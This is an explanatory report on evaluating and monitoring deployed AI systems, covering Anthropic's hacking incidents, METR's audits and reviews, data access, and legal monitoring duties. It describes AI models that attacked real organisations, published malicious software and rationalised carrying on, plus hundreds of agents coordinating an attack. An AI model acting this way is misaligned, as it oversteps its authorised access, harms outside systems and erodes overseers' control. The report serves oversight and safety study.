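OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident, which happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

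In all four incidents, an outside company had built a hacking exercise and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

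Anthropic tested these explanations by rerunning a model from the middle of an incident with one detail changed. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Separate copies of the model, shown the evidence from that run one piece at a time, judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. When the researchers added stronger hints just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it plainly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

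These experiments are better evidence about causes than the model's own explanation, but they have limits. The reruns began after the model had made many choices, and other models simulated some of the results and graded the behaviour. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident as closely, and it found no single cause in the models' training. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. This assessment did not cover the separate incident in UK AISI's testing.

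### What one case cannot show

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. One case showed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents could organise an attack together, which a developer might have doubted before July 2026. A case can also reveal a chain of causes, such as impossible tasks, a way to communicate and a mistaken belief about scoring. A developer can remove one of those causes without knowing how often the chain occurs.

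It is much harder to get a rate from such a case. METR found that 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, but that 58% may not hold for agents in general, because OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands and METR studied only those that used the board. The 700 decisions were also not independent, because the agents recruited and directed one another. A second experiment might have produced no attack, or a larger one.

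In Anthropic's case, the rate depends just as heavily on the denominator. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four runs. Seven out of 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 in 100 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Six of the seven came from the first search, and six out of 141,000 is about 4 in 100,000, nearly 3,000 times as high. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates are for one situation, which Anthropic chose because it had already gone wrong.

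Even good behaviour in a single case can be luck. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that in July Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but noted that one model had recognised its target was real and stopped without being told to. When Anthropic later reran that incident from earlier points, the same model continued the attack most of the time.

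## Who can evaluate a deployed system, and who must?

Most evaluations after release depend on records that only one or two organisations hold, such as a company's chatbot conversations or a hospital's treatment records. Often only the patient knows whether she followed a chatbot's advice. University researchers usually have none of this information.

| | Usually sees | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
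| Developer | The model, its training and tests, and logs from its own products | What people did after the conversation, and much of the use through other companies' products |
| Host (whoever runs the model on its servers) | How much each customer uses the model, and sometimes the text | What the customer uses the answers for |
| Deployer | Its own instructions and tools, complaints, and often outcomes | The model's training, and changes the supplier doesn't announce |
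| User | Their own conversations and what followed | Whether other people had the same problem |
| Outside evaluator | The public product, published reports and donated conversations | Private logs, versions used inside the company, and outcomes |

One company can have several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application. Mistral, by contrast, developed a model that Microsoft hosts for other companies to build on. Problems are harder to trace through a longer chain of companies, because customers expect suppliers to keep customer data confidential.

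Some faults can be found only by people with internal access. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' replies. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An outsider who tested the public chatbot during those eleven months could not have discovered this.

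### Linking use to harm

Stein and colleagues divide the information needed after release into three kinds. Hosts usually hold integration and usage information, which covers the applications and industries that use a model. An application's developer usually holds application usage information, which covers what people do with that particular product. Impact and incident information covers what happened to people, and often comes from hospitals, surveys or public statistics.

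None of these is enough alone. Suppose 40 in 10,000 patients with chest pain are treated too late at most hospitals, but 60 in 10,000 at hospitals that use a certain chatbot. A health authority needs incident records and a list of the chatbot's customers to notice even this. If 10% of the patients at those hospitals consulted the chatbot, and the rest fared the same as patients elsewhere, the rate x among chatbot users satisfies

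0.1x + 0.9 × 40 = 60

so x is 240 in 10,000, six times the usual rate. But if late treatment is just as common among patients who never opened the chatbot, the likelier cause is something else, such as a shortage of staff. To tell these apart, someone has to match conversations with treatment records, patient by patient. The match would still not prove that the chatbot was responsible, because people who consult it may differ from those who call an ambulance.

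Stein and colleagues argue that governments should arrange this kind of link, since companies have little incentive to share the data. They suggest starting with simple figures, such as how much each industry uses a model, what people use applications for, and how many requests a company declines. Even simple figures can have side effects, because a company that has to publish its misuse statistics may put less effort into finding misuse.

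Governments can request the data or legally require companies to provide it. Voluntary agreements are quicker and more flexible, but the most cooperative companies will supply the most information. Stein and colleagues point to a British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Their main evidence comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, links doctors' observations to a drug's effects across the population, and can then add a warning or remove the drug from sale. Chatbots change much more often than drugs do, so an AI regulator would also need to know which version each person used.

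### What gets in the way

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles common to all six categories of monitoring into five groups.

| Obstacle | Example from the report |
|---|---|
| Few trusted methods and tools | Organisations don't know what to do once they detect an anomaly |
| Poor visibility | In an exercise to find a model's hidden objective, the team without access to training data failed |
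| Pace of change | A supplier adds features to a product before its customers can check them against their policies |
| Incentives and culture | Suppliers have no incentive to build monitoring tools that customers won't pay for |
| Limited resources | An organisation with too few AI experts overlooks problems and becomes overconfident |

These obstacles can reinforce one another. A hospital without an AI specialist may not know which logs to request, and a supplier has little reason to provide them if nobody asks. Participants in NIST's workshops also left basic questions open, including who should monitor deployed systems and who can act on the findings.

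### Access for outside evaluators

With black-box access, evaluators can send a model requests and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the model's full reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and internal activity. Evaluators may also need information from outside the model, such as incident records, internal policies and interviews with staff.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Their assessments were mostly one-off, and companies often updated systems without giving evaluators access to assess the new risks. Companies could also influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published.

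Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts check a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. They define four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. At level 2, auditors need more inside information and examine risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally, and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art.

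They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead. An audit might approve the public chatbot and miss a riskier version that staff use internally, just as a test of Anthropic's public filters would have missed the contractors' platforms. It might also approve a configuration that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, and strong protection for the public service doesn't stop thieves from copying the weights from a poorly guarded server.

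Audit findings should therefore state the conditions under which they hold, and expire when those conditions change. For the hospital's chatbot, a finding might hold only for one model version with specific instructions and tools. Adding a tool would trigger a new review, and automated checks would look for smaller changes between reviews. Practices that change more slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, would need only periodic review.

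The proposal has not been tested as a whole, and many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might do so under such a scheme. METR is one of these organisations, and Brundage and colleagues count its review of an earlier Anthropic report among the first level 1 audits. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot does not show what would happen if a company did not want to take part.

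### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One section covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in settings where mistakes could be disastrous. Anthropic now rates this risk as low, up from very low in February. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

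In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the internal version of the report to work from and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

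METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

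These judgements are compatible. A hospital can be fairly sure that a chatbot hasn't changed any prescriptions if the chatbot has no access to them, even if nobody has checked its behaviour carefully. The hospital loses that assurance once it connects the chatbot to the prescribing system. METR's agreement likewise depends on limits that newer models may not have. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks.

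METR had much more access when it reviewed another section, on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

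More access did not mean more public evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

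In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October, six METR staff members could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems nearly as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

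Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic came across the transcripts of its fourth hacking incident while gathering records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These are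 good reasons to value METR's access, but they don't answer Gyges's point about authority. METR stays at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees, whereas a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

### Legal duties to monitor

So far, few of the legal duties to monitor AI systems apply to an ordinary commercial product. The table shows the main rules in the EU and the United States as of December 2026. These rules are separate from duties to report individual incidents.

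| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan | Applicable since August 2026, but in effect covers no systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers monitor high-risk systems in use and tell the developer about risks | Postponed to the same dates |
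| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk assess and reduce that risk; those that sign the code's safety chapter also agree to monitor models after release | Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026; signing the code is voluntary |
| US medical device law | Manufacturers investigate complaints, and the FDA can order further surveillance of certain devices | In force |
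| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies monitor "high-impact" AI for poor performance and harm | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations plan how to monitor their AI systems | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them |

Article 72 mainly requires developers to collect evidence, not to publish it. The plan is part of the technical documents that authorities can inspect, so researchers may never see the results. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital using a high-risk system will have to report problems it notices, which should give developers some of the outcome information they now lack. A separate EU law already requires medical devices to be monitored after sale, so the delay does not leave all medical AI unmonitored.

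The code of practice is more useful to outside evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. This access helps evaluators test a model, but not find out what happened to patients at a hospital that uses it.

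In the United States, evaluation duties depend heavily on what a product is for. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, while a chatbot that gives general health information may not. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes to an AI device and how to test them, then make those changes without a new application. But no general rule requires that every AI device's accuracy be measured continuously, and in September 2025 the FDA was still asking for public comments on how to measure performance in real use.

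The budget office's memorandum is stricter and requires a federal agency to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The rule covers a government hospital's use of AI in treatment decisions, but not a private hospital's use of the same product.

Rules also differ in the harms they cover. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU code at least partly covers social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave them out. A company could therefore comply with both state laws without measuring these effects, which are among the problems its own records are best suited to reveal.

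### What should follow a bad result

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. For an AI system, this means deciding in advance who is responsible for a result, what value triggers action, and what that person may do without asking permission.

Suppose a hospital grades 500 of its chatbot's conversations each week, and the chatbot normally omits an urgent warning in 2% of them. A bad week could be chance, so the hospital decides to act if it finds 20 or more omissions instead of the usual 10. If the true rate is still 2%, this will cause a false alarm about once every six years. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has slightly more than a 50% chance of noticing in any one week and about a 90% chance within three weeks. If three weeks is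 too long, it needs to grade more conversations or accept more false alarms. Some events, such as a single confirmed overdose caused by the chatbot, are serious enough to act on without waiting for a statistical test.

The hospital might name its chief nurse as the person responsible and let her send all urgent complaints to staff, restore the previous version or switch the chatbot off. She would need a deputy for nights and weekends, and a way to trace patients who had already received bad advice. The supplier might have to correct the model, but the hospital should be able to protect its patients in the meantime. NIST's voluntary framework likewise advises organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems that don't perform as intended.

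At AI developers, the person who raises the alarm about a model is often not the person who can stop it, and both may work for a company that profits from its release. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. Companies can also change their own thresholds, and the August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy since its previous report.

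*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute about how binding such policies should be. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that Anthropic had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps if a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also lets a company move the threshold just as complying becomes burdensome. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would be a compromise.

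Withdrawal works only while somebody controls access to the model. A developer can remove a model from its own servers, but it can't delete copies of the weights people have already downloaded. One participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If most people use the model through a few large hosts, those hosts can still stop offering it, and application developers can switch to another model. Stein and colleagues point out that people can also run open models on their own hardware, where nobody else receives the usage data. This gives people who want to misuse a model a strong reason to run it themselves.

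After a bad result, the developer of an open model can publish a warning, release a corrected version and help hosts block the old one. These steps protect careful users much better than they restrain malicious ones. Open weights do help evaluators, because anyone with suitable hardware can examine the model's internal activity and repeat tests years later.

### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Companies and researchers raise several objections to wider monitoring and access, the simplest of which is cost. Human reviewers are expensive, agents produce very long records, and a small clinic can't afford its own evaluation team. One reply is to match the effort to the danger. A clinic that uses AI to draft newsletters may need only a way to report mistakes, while one that uses it to sort urgent patients should regularly grade a sample of cases. Clinics that use the same product could also share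 the expense, though each would still need to check for problems specific to its own patients.

Deciding who should pay is harder. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that the studies drug manufacturers fund after a product goes on sale can be of low quality. An auditor who depends on a company's fees may also hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Public funding would reduce that dependence, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough.

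Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for the deepest kinds of access. Information about training methods could help a competitor, and stolen weights could be used without safeguards. Every outside evaluator who holds such information is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has spent more on security since.

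Developers are not perfectly secure either. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. They argue that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. For example, a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, then give the full report to its board or a regulator and a redacted version to the public. AI could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack found that investigators can overlook a model's mistakes in such summaries.

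Such arrangements protect secrets, but they can't stop a company from redacting evidence just because it is embarrassing. An independent person with access to the full report could check whether each redaction was justified. METR discloses redactions that affect its conclusions, but this is a weaker protection because readers learn that evidence is missing without being able to judge it.

Privacy limits what even a willing company can share. Rao and colleagues point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names is not always enough, because the time and details of a request can identify the person who made it. Evaluators can sometimes send their questions to the company and receive only grouped results, as outside researchers did in Anthropic's pilot. They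 can also use donated conversations, but donors may not resemble other users.

Neither method easily connects a conversation with what happened to the patient afterwards. A trusted organisation could link the company's and the hospital's records in a secure system, replace names with codes and release only the totals. At the late-treatment rate of 240 in 10,000, a hospital with 500 chatbot users would have about 12 cases. Breaking down so few cases by age and complaint would risk someone recognising a patient. Several hospitals could pool their records to get more cases, but they would then have to trust the organisation with many more patients' data.
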